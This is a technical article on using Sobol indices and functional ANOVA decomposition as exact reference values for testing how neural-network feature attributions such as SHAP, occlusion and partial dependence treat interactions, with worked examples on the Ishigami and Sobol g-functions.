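# Sobol variance decomposition as a ground truth for testing whether neural-network feature attributions capture interactions

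## Attributions, interactions and the variance decomposition

A feature attribution assigns each input of a model a number for its contribution to the output. People use attributions to explain neural networks, whose inner workings are too complicated to interpret directly. For a network that predicts medical costs, an attribution might assign so many dollars of one patient's prediction to smoking and so many to age. The Sobol decomposition comes from sensitivity analysis, which studies how a computer model's output responds to its inputs. It splits the variance of a function's output into parts due to single inputs and parts due to inputs acting together. These parts can be computed exactly for some formulas, so they could serve as the correct answers that attribution research badly lacks for testing its methods.

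Most attributions are local, meaning that they concern one prediction at a time. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define a local attribution as a vector e = (e_1, …, e_D), where e_j is the estimated importance of input j for the prediction f(x). A common recipe is to remove the input and record the change:

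e_j = f(x) − f(x with input j removed)

A network with three inputs cannot run on only two, so removing an input means replacing its value. The removal rule specifies whether the replacement is a fixed baseline value, a draw from the input's marginal distribution, or a draw from its distribution conditional on the inputs kept.

### What one number per input can hide

In the function f(x) = x1 + x2·x3, x1 adds its own value to the output whatever the values of the other two inputs. x2 and x3 affect the output only through their product, so x2 has no effect when x3 is zero. The term x2·x3 is an interaction, which is a part of the function that depends on two or more inputs and cannot be written as a sum of functions of fewer inputs.

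At the point (1, 2, 2), the output is 1 + 4 = 5. With a baseline of zero, removing x1 lowers the output by 1, and removing either x2 or x3 lowers it by 4. These drops add up to 9 rather than 5 because the product is counted twice. Some methods, of which SHAP is the best known, avoid this by making the attributions add up to the change in output. SHAP splits the product equally between its two factors, which gives attributions of 1 for x1 and 2 each for x2 and x3.

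The function g(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 has no interaction, but at (1, 2, 2) it has the same output as f, 5, and the same attribution, (1, 2, 2). The two functions still behave quite differently. If x3 drops to zero, f falls to 1 while g falls only to 3, and x2 then has no influence on f but keeps its full influence on g. Neither attribution is wrong, strictly speaking, but the one for f includes the interaction in the scores of single inputs, and it can't be recovered from those three numbers alone.

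This happens on real data too. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, labelled inputs by how they act in a given prediction: on their own, amplified by the other inputs, made redundant by them, switched off, or reversed in direction. In random forests fitted to four real datasets, between 45% and 57% of pairs of inputs with nearly the same SHAP value (same sign, at most 10% apart, same dataset) had different labels. The exact figure depends on Oh's labelling rules and on keeping only the 812 of 3,360 cases with a confident label and a relevant effect, but a rate of about half is unlikely to come from just a few odd predictions.

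Methods also differ in how they fold in the interaction. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared four kinds of explanation that describe a whole model as a sum of one-input terms, and found that they characterise the non-additive part of the model differently. Two methods can therefore disagree about an interaction even when neither has a bug.

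### Why real data offer no answer to check against

When two attributions for a network trained on real data disagree, there is no known correct answer to check them against. Nobody knows the formula that generated the data, and although the network's own formula is fully available, nobody can identify its interactions just by reading the weights.

Researchers have mostly responded by scoring explanations on internal criteria. A systematic review cited by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families. The most prominent measure fidelity, or how well the explanation reproduces the model's output. But very different explanations can reproduce an output equally well, as f and g do at (1, 2, 2). Removing an input from a real record and measuring the change in output can also be unreliable, because the input has to be replaced with an estimated value, and the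 resulting record may be unlike anything in the data. The measured change then partly reflects how the network reacts to strange inputs.

A usable reference should follow from the definition of the function, because a reference produced by an attribution method only tests whether two methods agree. It should separate what an input does alone from what it does jointly with others. It should also concern the same function that the method is explaining, since a network trained on samples of a formula may differ from the formula. Oh therefore runs every synthetic experiment twice, once on the true formula, where any error comes from the explanation method, and once on fitted models, where the model's errors also contribute.

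Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that earlier synthetic benchmarks for tabular data assign each input one global weight, while an attribution concerns a single prediction. The same objection applies to Sobol indices, which are also global. However, the decomposition behind them has a value at every point, so one can either compare attributions with those values directly or aggregate the attributions over many points and compare the result with the indices.

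### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The decomposition goes by the name of functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance in statistics. It needs a function f with finite variance and a distribution for its inputs, and in its standard form it needs the inputs to be independent. It writes f as a constant plus one component f_u for each non-empty set u of inputs:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ_i f_i(x_i) + Σ_{i<j} f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_{1…d}(x_1, …, x_d)

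The constant f_∅ is the mean of f. The other components follow one after another, from small sets to large ones, by the rule that Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, state as

f_u(x) = E[ f(x) − Σ_{v⊊u} f_v(x) | x_u ]

In words: subtract from f everything that the smaller sets inside u already account for, then average what is left over all the inputs outside u. For a single input this gives the main effect, f_i = E[f | x_i] − f_∅. For a pair it gives f_ij = E[f | x_i, x_j] − f_i − f_j − f_∅, which is whatever the two inputs do together beyond the sum of what each does alone. One can also skip the recursion. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give the equivalent explicit formula, an alternating sum of conditional averages:

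f_u(x) = Σ_{v⊆u} (−1)^{|u|−|v|} E[ f | x_v ]

where |u| is the number of inputs in u.

Two properties make the decomposition useful. First, each component averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. This is immediate for a main effect. For a pair, when we average f_ij over x_j with x_i fixed, the terms E[f | x_i], f_i and f_∅ cancel. This leaves the average of f_j given x_i, which is zero because x_j is independent of x_i. The same argument covers every larger component by induction on the size of the set.

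The second property is orthogonality: the product of any two different components has mean zero. This follows from the first property, by an argument that appears in *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013). If u and v are different sets, then some input j belongs to only one of them, say u. When we average the product f_u·f_v over x_j first, f_v factors out because it does not depend on x_j, and the remaining average of f_u over x_j is zero.

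Orthogonality removes every covariance term from the variance of the sum, which leaves

Var f = Σ_u σ_u², where σ_u² = Var f_u

Each part of the output variance thus belongs to exactly one set of inputs. This requires the inputs to be independent. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that when inputs are correlated, the components are no longer orthogonal and the identity does not hold.

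### The indices, worked out for one function

A function of d inputs has 2^d − 1 component variances, which is seven for three inputs and 1,023 for ten. Because there are so many, people usually work with sums of them, and four of these sums matter here.

- The first-order index S_i = σ_i² / Var f is the share of output variance due to the main effect of input i.
- The total index T_i is the share due to all components that involve input i, so it adds up σ_u² over every set u that contains i and divides by Var f.
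- The superset index of a pair, or of a larger set, is the share due to all components that contain the whole of that set.
- The mean dimension is the average size |u| of the input sets, weighted by their shares of variance.

The mean dimension equals the sum of the total indices, because a component that involves three inputs, for example, counts toward three of the T_i. It is 1 for a purely additive function and rises as inputs interact in larger groups. Hoyt and Owen estimated it for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They found values between 1.35 and 2.0 for the scores that feed the network's last layer, so most of the variance in those scores comes from pixels acting alone or in groups of two or three.

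Now let x1, x2 and x3 in f(x) = x1 + x2·x3 be independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The components are:

- f_∅ = E[x1] + E[x2]·E[x3] = 0
- f_1 = E[f | x1] = x1 + 0 = x1
- f_2 = E[f | x2] = 0 + x2·E[x3] = 0, and f_3 = 0 in the same way
- f_12 = E[f | x1, x2] − f_1 − f_2 = x1 − x1 − 0 = 0, and likewise f_13 = 0
- f_23 = E[f | x2, x3] − f_2 − f_3 = x2·x3
- f_123 = f − x1 − x2·x3 = 0

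Only two components are nonzero. The first has variance Var x1 = 1 and the second has variance E[x2²]·E[x3²] = 1, so Var f = 2. The main effect of x1 accounts for half of this, so S_1 = T_1 = 1/2. The inputs x2 and x3 have no main effects, so S_2 = S_3 = 0, but their interaction accounts for the other half, so T_2 = T_3 = 1/2. The superset index is 1/2 for the pair {2, 3} and zero for the other two pairs and for the triple. The mean dimension is (1·1 + 2·1)/2 = 3/2, which equals the sum of the total indices.

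Someone who computed only first-order indices would conclude that x2 and x3 are irrelevant. This error is detectable because the S_i sum to 1/2, whereas those of an additive function sum to 1. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives a similar example in which the inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If each amount has a small index but the pair has a large one, compounds containing both elements probably play an important role.

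The Sobol indices depend on the input distribution as well as the formula. If x2 and x3 have mean 1 instead of 0, then x2·x3 = 1 + (x2 − 1) + (x3 − 1) + (x2 − 1)(x3 − 1), so x2 and x3 each have a main effect that they lacked before. The table compares this case with the original one and with the additive function g.

| Function and inputs | Var f | S_1, S_2, S_3 | T_1, T_2, T_3 | Superset index of {2, 3} | Mean dimension |
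|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2·x3, all means 0 | 2 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| x1 + x2·x3, x2 and x3 with mean 1 | 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| x1 + x2 + x3, all means 0 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Attributions likewise depend on the removal rule. For the product term x2x3 and a fixed baseline b, Fumagalli and colleagues derive an interaction of (x2 − b2)(x3 − b3), and the rest of the product goes into the main effects and the constant. A fair comparison therefore has to match the removal rule with the input distribution. Otherwise the attribution and the Sobol index separate main effects from interactions differently.

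The difference T_i − S_i is the share of variance due to interactions that involve input i, but it does not identify which inputs i interacts with. With four independent standard normal inputs, the functions x1·x2 + x3·x4 and x1·x3 + x2·x4 both have every S_i equal to 0 and every T_i equal to 1/2, although they share no interacting pair. The superset index of the pair {1, 2} distinguishes them, since it is 1/2 for the first function and 0 for the second.

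None of this requires anyone to compute the components first. Draw a random input x, redraw only x_i from its distribution, and call the changed input x′. Then

T_i = E[ (f(x) − f(x′))² ] / (2 Var f)

For x2 in the running example, the change in output is (x2 − x2′)·x3, whose mean square is 2·1 = 2, and dividing by 2·2 gives 1/2 as before. The total index is, up to a constant, the average squared effect of replacing one input with a fresh draw. Removal-based attributions measure something very close to this at a single point, which is a large part of the reason to expect the two to be comparable. The superset index can also be written as the mean square of a contrast, a form that *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) includes in its review of these measures. For a pair, the contrast is f(x) minus the two outputs with one of the inputs redrawn, plus the output with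 both redrawn. In the running example it equals (x2 − x2′)(x3 − x3′), with mean square 4. Dividing by 4 gives the component variance of 1, and dividing again by Var f gives 1/2.

### Where the indices come from

This mathematics was first developed for purposes other than explaining models. The decomposition dates to 1948, when Hoeffding studied U-statistics (averages of a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample) in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. Ilya Sobol' reached it independently in 1969 while working on numerical integration. In *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, Owen (2012) calls Hoeffding's approach analysis, because he took the function apart by averaging, and the approach of Sobol' synthesis, because he expanded the function in basis functions and then grouped the terms by the set of inputs they involve.

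Sobol' (1990) introduced the sensitivity indices in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, a Russian paper translated into English in 1993. He later called their definition more or less evident, and saw the real advance in the Monte Carlo algorithm that estimates them from function values alone. *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (Homma and Saltelli, 1996) presents the total index, which it calls the "total effect" index, as new. Hoyt and Owen credit Homma and Saltelli with it, but Owen had earlier credited Sobol' with both indices. The disagreement is probably about what counts as introducing an index, since the total index T_i equals one minus the variance share of all components that leave out input i, and Sobol' had already treated arbitrary groups of inputs. Giles Hooker introduced the superset index in 2004.

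Machine learning researchers later rediscovered much of this, mostly without reference to sensitivity analysis. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that partial dependence, a popular way to plot an input's average effect, is a rediscovery of terms in Hoeffding's decomposition, and that many users of functional ANOVA in machine learning are unaware of its roots. This separation may explain why attribution methods and Sobol indices developed in parallel for years with little systematic comparison.

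A mismatch with S_i or T_i is evidence that a method attributes interactions incorrectly only if theory has first established which quantity the method should reproduce. Suppose that three methods explain f at many random points, and that their attributions, converted into shares of variance, are (1/2, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The first agrees with the first-order indices and the second with the total indices. The third agrees with neither, but it results from dividing the variance of x2·x3 equally between x2 and x3.

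## Test functions with exactly known indices

A disagreement between an attribution and a Sobol index is evidence against the attribution only if the index is correct, and the safest way to ensure that is to calculate the index by hand. Test functions make this possible because each is a formula with a stated input distribution, under which its component variances can be calculated exactly. Sensitivity analysts have used a few of them for decades to check their estimators.

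### The Ishigami function

Ishigami and Homma introduced a very popular one in 1990. It has three independent inputs, each uniform on [−π, π]:

f(x) = sin x1 + 7 sin²x2 + 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1

The decomposition needs only a few averages over that interval. The mean of sin x is 0, that of sin²x is 1/2 and that of sin⁴x is 3/8, while x⁴ has mean π⁴/5 and x⁸ has mean π⁸/9. The constant is therefore f_∅ = 7/2, and the recursion from small sets to large ones gives:

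- f_1 = (1 + 0.1·π⁴/5)·sin x1 ≈ 2.948·sin x1
- f_2 = 7·(sin²x2 − 1/2)
- f_3 = 0, because averaging over x1 removes the only term that contains x3
- f_13 = 0.1·(x3⁴ − π⁴/5)·sin x1

These components and the constant already add up to f, so f_12, f_23 and f_123 are all zero. The variances are:

- σ_1² = 2.948²·(1/2) = 4.346
- σ_2² = 49·(3/8 − 1/4) = 6.125
- σ_13² = 0.01·(π⁸/9 − π⁸/25)·(1/2) = 3.374

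Dividing by the total variance, 13.845, gives first-order indices S = (0.314, 0.442, 0) and total indices T = (0.558, 0.442, 0.244). *The Ishigami function*, a page in the documentation of the open-source uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, gives the same results in closed form for general coefficients a and b, which are 7 and 0.1 here.

This function is useful partly because x3 has no main effect, yet almost a quarter of the output variance involves it. x3 only rescales sin x1, which averages to zero, so the effect of x3 averages out over x1.

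Second, S and T rank x1 and x2 differently. S_i is the share of output variance we should expect to remove by learning input i alone, and it is largest for x2. T_i is the share we should expect to remain after learning every input except i, and it is largest for x1. A third measure, the Shapley effect, splits each component variance equally among the inputs involved. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) gives formulas for this function that yield Shapley effects of 0.436, 0.442 and 0.122 for x1, x2 and x3, which nearly ties x1 and x2. An attribution method that ranks x1 first therefore agrees with T but not with S or the Shapley effect.

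The coefficients also need to be stated, because two versions of the function are in use. *Ishigami Function*, from the Python test-function library UQTestFuns, lists both b = 0.1 and b = 0.05. It lists b = 0.1 first, but the analytical variance it gives, 8.917, is for b = 0.05. With b = 0.05 the indices become S = (0.219, 0.687, 0) and T = (0.313, 0.687, 0.095), so x2 ranks first on both, and S and T no longer disagree about the top input.

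### The Sobol g-function

The Ishigami function has exactly one interaction, of fixed order. The Sobol g-function has interactions of every order and works for any number of inputs. According to UQTestFuns' *Sobol’-G Function*, it began in 1992 as a test for numerical integration, and Saltelli and Sobol' added the adjustable coefficients a_j in 1995:

f(x) = Π_j (|4x_j − 2| + a_j) / (1 + a_j)

The inputs are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. This makes |4x_j − 2| uniform on [0, 2], with mean 1 and variance 1/3. Each factor therefore equals 1 + h_j, where h_j = (|4x_j − 2| − 1)/(1 + a_j) has mean zero and variance

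c_j = 1 / (3(1 + a_j)²)

Multiplying out the product of the (1 + h_j) gives one term for each set of inputs. Each term averages to zero over any of its own inputs, so these terms are the components, and nobody has to run the recursion. Their variances are

σ_u² = Π_{j∈u} c_j, and Var f = Π_j (1 + c_j) − 1

A small a_j makes input j important. Its factor ranges from 0 to 2 when a_j = 0, but only from 0.75 to 1.25 when a_j = 3. Lowering the coefficients increases the variance from both main effects and interactions, but interactions grow faster because their variances are products of several c_j. With eight inputs, interactions account for about 1% of the output variance when every a_j = 9 and 70% when every a_j = 0. Sobol′ worked out an intermediate example with a_1 = a_2 = 0 and the other six coefficients equal to 3. In that example, S_1 = S_2 = 0.329, the interaction of x1 and x2 alone accounts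 for 11.0% of the variance, and all interactions together account for about 22%.

Some choices of coefficients therefore make the function almost useless for testing whether attributions capture interactions. For an eight-input version, SALib, a widely used Python package for sensitivity analysis, lists first-order indices that sum to about 0.93. A method that ignored interactions would still look roughly right on this version.

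A more basic limitation is that, with the usual non-negative coefficients, c_j is at most 1/3, so the variance of a pair's own component is at most a third of either input's main-effect variance. *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices* (Azzini, Mara and Rosati, 2020) avoids this by using negative coefficients. Its a_1 = −1.13 gives c_1 ≈ 19.7 and a total index of about 0.95. But no choice of coefficients produces an input that interacts without a main effect, or a pair that does not interact at all.

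### Three small diagnostic functions

Simpler functions are better for finding out what exactly a method gets wrong. Three of them cover most of the ground.

The first test function is x1 + x2², with independent standard normal inputs and a third input, x3, that the formula does not use. The variance of x1 is 1 and the variance of x2² is 2, so S and T are both (1/3, 2/3, 0). The function is additive, so any interaction that a method reports is false. The square tests whether a method treats curvature in one input as an interaction. The attribution to x3 should be zero.

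The second test function is the product x1·x2 of two independent standard normals. The interaction accounts for all of the variance, so both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. Giving the inputs nonzero means creates main effects, and shifting both means to 3 reduces the interaction's share of the variance to about 5%.

The third is three-way parity, also known as XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its three bits are 1. If we code each bit as −1 or +1 with equal probability, parity is, up to sign and scale, the product x1·x2·x3. Knowing one or two of the bits does not help predict the output, so all components vanish except f_123. The superset index of every pair is still 1, because f_123 contains every pair. The correct result for each pair is therefore zero for a method that measures only two-input components, and the full variance for a method meant to measure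 every interaction involving both inputs.

| Function | Inputs | S | T | Pairs with nonzero superset index | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami, b = 0.1 | uniform on [−π, π] | 0.314, 0.442, 0 | 0.558, 0.442, 0.244 | {1, 3}: 0.244 | 1.244 |
| Ishigami, b = 0.05 | uniform on [−π, π] | 0.219, 0.687, 0 | 0.313, 0.687, 0.095 | {1, 3}: 0.095 | 1.095 |
| x1 + x2², x3 unused | standard normal | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | none | 1 |
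| x1·x2 | standard normal | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | {1, 2}: 1 | 2 |
| Three-way parity | fair bits | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | all three: 1 | 3 |

### Estimating the indices when there is no closed form

A trained network also has Sobol indices, but nobody can integrate it by hand. The usual approach is Monte Carlo estimation, which draws two independent random points x and z, evaluates the network at points that mix their coordinates, and averages over many draws.

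The estimator for S_i goes by the name of pick-freeze. It keeps x_i and takes every other coordinate from z. Given x_i, the outputs at x and at the mixed point are independent and have the same mean, E[f | x_i]. Their covariance is therefore the variance of that mean, which is σ_i²:

S_i = Cov( f(x), f(x_i, z_rest) ) / Var f

For T_i we do the opposite. We replace x_i with z_i, keep the other inputs, and take half the mean squared change, as in the earlier formula. We halve it because each component that involves i appears in the change at two values of x_i, and these two uncorrelated copies together add 2σ_u² to the mean square. Components that don't involve i cancel.

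We estimate the superset index of a pair from the double difference, the four-output contrast described earlier. Only components that contain both i and j remain in it, each in four uncorrelated copies, so we divide its mean square by 4 and by Var f. If i and j are a null pair, meaning they have no interaction in the test function, the double difference is zero on every draw. Fruth, Roustant and Kuhnt point out in *Total Interaction Index* that the estimate is then exactly zero for any sample size, which is very convenient.

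Estimating all the S_i and T_i takes N(d + 2) function evaluations for d inputs. The procedure uses N sampled points A, another N sampled points B, and, for each input i, a copy of A with coordinate i taken from B. The copy differs from A only in x_i, so comparing their function values gives T_i, and it shares only x_i with B, so comparing it with B gives S_i. With three inputs and N = 1,000, this takes 5,000 evaluations.

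The same evaluations also yield the superset indices, at least in principle. The copies for i and j differ only in those two inputs, so, as Owen notes with credit to Saltelli, they also give the joint total index T_{ij}, the share due to all components that involve i or j. The superset index is then T_i + T_j − T_{ij}. But this subtracts noisy estimates, so the result for null pairs is no longer exactly zero. The double difference needs one more evaluation per pair, which for ten inputs raises the total from 12 to 57 evaluations per draw. The extra evaluations are probably worthwhile for a formula or a small network. Owen reports that Fruth and colleagues found the double difference the best of four estimators.

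There are also many formulas for T_i, and some are better than others. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, compared eight of them on thousands of randomly generated functions with between 3 and 100 inputs. The half mean squared change, which they credit to Jansen, was among the best, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between estimated and true rankings of the inputs. Four others had median correlations of only 0.2 to 0.35, and some of these regularly produced indices below 0 or above 1. The "true" values were themselves large-sample estimates from Jansen's formula, which may have favoured it slightly, but the gap is too wide for this to explain much of it.

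### Sampling error and thresholds

The variance of a Monte Carlo average falls as 1/N, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. For the Ishigami function with b = 0.1, the calculated standard error with N = 1,000 independent draws is about 0.016 for T_3 and 0.043 for S_3, if the outputs are centred on their mean and the total variance is known. The true value of S_3 is zero, so an estimate of 0.04 is no evidence of a main effect.

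This problem is worse for first-order indices than for the others. The estimators for T_i and for pairs average squares, so they can't go negative, and they return exactly zero when the true value is zero. Owen proved that no unbiased estimator of this sum-of-squares kind exists for S_i when there is more than one input. OpenTURNS's *Estimate Sobol’ indices for the Ishigami function by a sampling method* states that the estimate of S_3 has a 50% chance of being zero or negative. Azzini and colleagues repeated a small-sample estimation 100 times and found negative values for S_3. The standard estimators also sometimes put S_2 above T_2, which is impossible for the true indices.

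They also added 100 to the function. This doesn't change any variance, but it made the standard estimates of S_1 and S_3 much worse, because the standard estimator multiplies differences by the raw output. Sobol′ had already recommended subtracting an approximate mean first, which is also advisable for a network whose outputs are far from zero, such as one that predicts house prices. Azzini and colleagues propose a more symmetric estimator that requires 2N(d + 1) function evaluations. Its estimate of S_i never exceeds its estimate of T_i, and the two are equal at any sample size if input i has no interactions.

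In practice, estimates need a threshold below which they are treated as zero. In *Plots for XAI*, Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt estimated the Ishigami variances from a sample of size 100. They got 4.116 for σ_1², 6.384 for σ_2² and 3.133 for the pair {1, 3}. Both null pairs came out as exactly 0, but the main effect of x3, whose true value is 0, came out as 0.041. Their example cut-off of 0.1 removes this false effect and keeps all the real ones. In general, the threshold should be a few standard errors above zero rather than a fixed 0.1, so it should shrink as N grows.

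### Choosing a set of test functions

No single standard function is enough. A good set should include pairs of inputs that do not interact, to catch methods that report interactions everywhere. It should also include inputs that interact but have no main effects, because a method can otherwise score well by reporting interactions between inputs with large main effects. Finally, it should include interactions of order three or more, which a method built for pairs may miss or misreport as pairs. The Ishigami function meets the first two requirements, and the g-function meets only the third.

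Puy and colleagues object more broadly that each standard test function represents one kind of behaviour, usually with few inputs and uniform distributions. Their random functions include products for 30% to 50% of all possible input pairs and 10% to 30% of all triples. However, the factors in these products do not have mean zero, so part of each product falls into lower-order components, and the exact indices are not available. Puy and colleagues mention orthogonal basis functions as a remedy but leave them for future work.

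The remedy is easy enough in simple cases. If every factor has mean 0 and variance 1, then each product of distinct inputs is its own component, and its variance is just its squared coefficient. Take

f(x) = x1 + x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6

with six independent standard normal inputs. The three terms have variance 1 each, so every total index is 1/3, while only x1 has a first-order index above zero. Of the 15 pairs, 11 are null. Putting different coefficients on the terms makes the total indices unequal, so that rankings can be tested too, and replacing the normals with uniform inputs of the same mean and variance leaves the indices unchanged but reduces the sampling error.

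Sobol indices depend on the input distribution as well as the formula, so a test function has to specify both. For example, if x1 in the Ishigami function is uniform on [0, π] instead of [−π, π], sin x1 is never negative and has mean 2/π, so the effect of x3 no longer averages out over x1. The variance of all components that involve x3 is still 3.374, but 81% of it moves from the interaction into a main effect. The first-order indices change from (0.314, 0.442, 0) to (0.080, 0.593, 0.265), and x3, which had no main effect before, now has a larger one than x1.

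## What each attribution method should equal on a known function

To test an attribution method against exact component variances, we need to know which combination of them the method should reproduce. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise, but some probably comes from differences in the methods' formulas.

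### Four methods and their formulas

Let F_S(x) be the average output when we keep the inputs in the set S at their values in x and replace the others according to the removal rule. Keeping every input gives f(x), and keeping none gives a constant, F_∅. Let D be the set of all d inputs, and D∖i the set of all inputs except i. Three of the four methods below compute differences between these averages.

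- Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, keeps only input i. Centred on the average output, it is PD_i(x) = F_i(x) − F_∅.
- Occlusion replaces only input i. Zeiler and Fergus used it in 2014 to mask parts of images. It is Occ_i(x) = f(x) − F_{D∖i}(x).
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, adds the inputs one at a time and records the change in output when input i arrives, averaged over all possible orders. As a formula, SHAP_i(x) = Σ_{S⊆D∖i} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( F_{S∪i}(x) − F_S(x) ).
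- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in 2017, moves all the inputs together along a straight line from a baseline point b to x and accumulates the gradient on the way. It is IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i( b + α(x − b) ) dα.

The SHAP values of a prediction add up to f(x) − F_∅, and integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(b). Partial dependence and occlusion have no such property if inputs interact. Exact SHAP values require F_S for all 2^d subsets, while the partial dependence and occlusion differences require only two averages per input. People often use approximations such as KernelSHAP, which samples subsets and fits a weighted regression. The references below are for exact values, so an approximation can differ from them through sampling error alone.

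### Removal rules and the treatment of interactions

Fumagalli and colleagues organise these and many other methods by two choices. One is the removal rule, which can be baseline, marginal or conditional. Each rule gives different averages F_S, and therefore its own functional ANOVA decomposition. The other is how much of the interactions involving an input to include in that input's score. A pure effect includes none, a partial effect includes a share, and a full effect includes all.

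F_S is the sum of all components f_u whose inputs lie inside S, including the constant. For partial dependence, S contains only i, so subtracting the constant leaves the main effect f_i, which is the pure effect. For occlusion, subtracting F_{D∖i} from f removes every component that does not involve i. This leaves the full effect, which is the sum of all f_u with i in u.

SHAP takes one more step. Suppose we add the inputs in a random order. The component f_u enters the running total at the moment when the last member of u arrives, and each member of u is equally likely to be last. Input i therefore receives f_u with probability 1/|u|, and on average

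SHAP_i(x) = Σ_{u∋i} f_u(x) / |u|

This is the partial effect. A two-input interaction adds half its value to each input, and a three-input interaction adds a third to each. Sources differ on SHAP's removal rule. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, class the original method as marginal, while Ferrere and colleagues relate it to conditional expectations. The two rules give the same values when inputs are independent, as they are throughout this section.

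Fumagalli and colleagues test their scheme on a function with independent standard normal inputs,

F(x) = 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3

and a fourth input that the function ignores. At the point (1, 1, 1, 1) every product equals 1, so the exact attributions are easy to read off. The pure effects are (2, 2, 2, 0), the partial effects are (2.83, 2.83, 2.33, 0) and the full effects are (4, 4, 3, 0). Only the partial effects add up to the output of 8.

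The choice can change the sign of an attribution. In the same work, Fumagalli and colleagues explain how a language model scores the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" has a negative pure effect, yet its partial effect is positive because the word interacts positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable". Someone who saw both scores without their definitions would probably suspect that one was wrong.

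### From attributions to shares of variance

All three methods so far are weighted sums of components. Write the attribution as Σ_{u∋i} w_u·f_u(x), where the weight w_u is 1 for every u under occlusion, 1/|u| under SHAP, and, under partial dependence, 1 for the main effect and 0 for everything else. With independent inputs and marginal removal, the components have mean zero and are orthogonal. When we square the attribution and average over x, all the cross terms vanish:

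mean square of the attribution = Σ_{u∋i} w_u²·σ_u²

For partial dependence the result is σ_i², the unnormalised first-order index. For occlusion it is Σ_{u∋i} σ_u², the unnormalised total index. For SHAP it is

Σ_{u∋i} σ_u² / |u|²

which is neither of the two. It is not the Shapley effect either, because squaring the attribution also squares the weights. We get the Shapley effect from the covariance of the attribution with the output. There each weight appears only once:

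covariance with the output = Σ_{u∋i} w_u·σ_u²

For SHAP, the covariance between feature i's attribution and the function's output is Σ_{u∋i} σ_u²/|u|. For partial dependence and occlusion, this covariance equals the attribution's mean square, because these methods weight each Sobol component by 0 or 1, and squaring leaves those weights unchanged.

In the Ishigami function with b = 0.1, x3's only nonzero component is its interaction with x1, which has variance 3.374 out of a total of 13.845. Partial dependence leaves out this interaction and gives 0. SHAP assigns half of it to x3, so the variance of x3's SHAP value is a quarter of the interaction's variance, or 0.061 of the total. Occlusion gives the interaction's full share of the total, 0.244. The covariance of x3's SHAP value with the output is 0.122 of the total.

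| Summary, as a share of output variance | Weight on the variance of a k-input component | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean square of partial dependence (S_i) | 1 if k = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.314 | 0.442 | 0 |
| Mean square of SHAP | 1/k² | 0.375 | 0.442 | 0.061 |
| Covariance of SHAP with the output (Shapley effect) | 1/k | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.122 |
| Mean square of occlusion (T_i) | 1 | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.244 |

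Exact SHAP values would therefore fail a test against either Sobol index. They would seem to include a nonexistent main effect for x3 when compared with S_3, and to omit three quarters of its importance when compared with T_3. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the SHAP values in the table are exact. The methods also differ on which input ranks first, as S and T do. Each method needs its own reference. Only x2, which has no interactions, gets the same number in every row.

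The SHAP values add up to the output's full deviation from its mean, but their mean squares add up to only 0.878 of the variance. The missing 0.122 is a covariance term. The SHAP values of x1 and x3 are correlated because each contains half of the same interaction, and the mean squares don't include this correlation.

These reference values assume an exact average over the replaced values, but software averages over a finite number K of draws. For occlusion, the extra noise multiplies the expected mean square by 1 + 1/K. A single random replacement therefore doubles it, which is why the earlier formula for T_i has a factor of 2. The same doubling occurs in permutation feature importance, which shuffles one input and measures the rise in prediction error. For a perfect model and squared error, the expected rise is twice the unnormalised total index.

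SHAP can be worse, because the mean square of its estimated values depends on the number of background points. For the product x1·x2 of two standard normals, the exact mean square is 1/4 for each input, but with K random background points its expected value is 1/4 + 3/(4K). That is four times the exact value with one background point, 30% too large with ten, and about 0.6% too large with the 512 that Fumagalli and colleagues use. The covariance with the output does not have this bias, because the noise enters it linearly and averages out. I think this is a decent practical reason to prefer the covariance when testing SHAP, apart from its link to the Shapley effect.

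### Shapley effects and the ordering of the three indices

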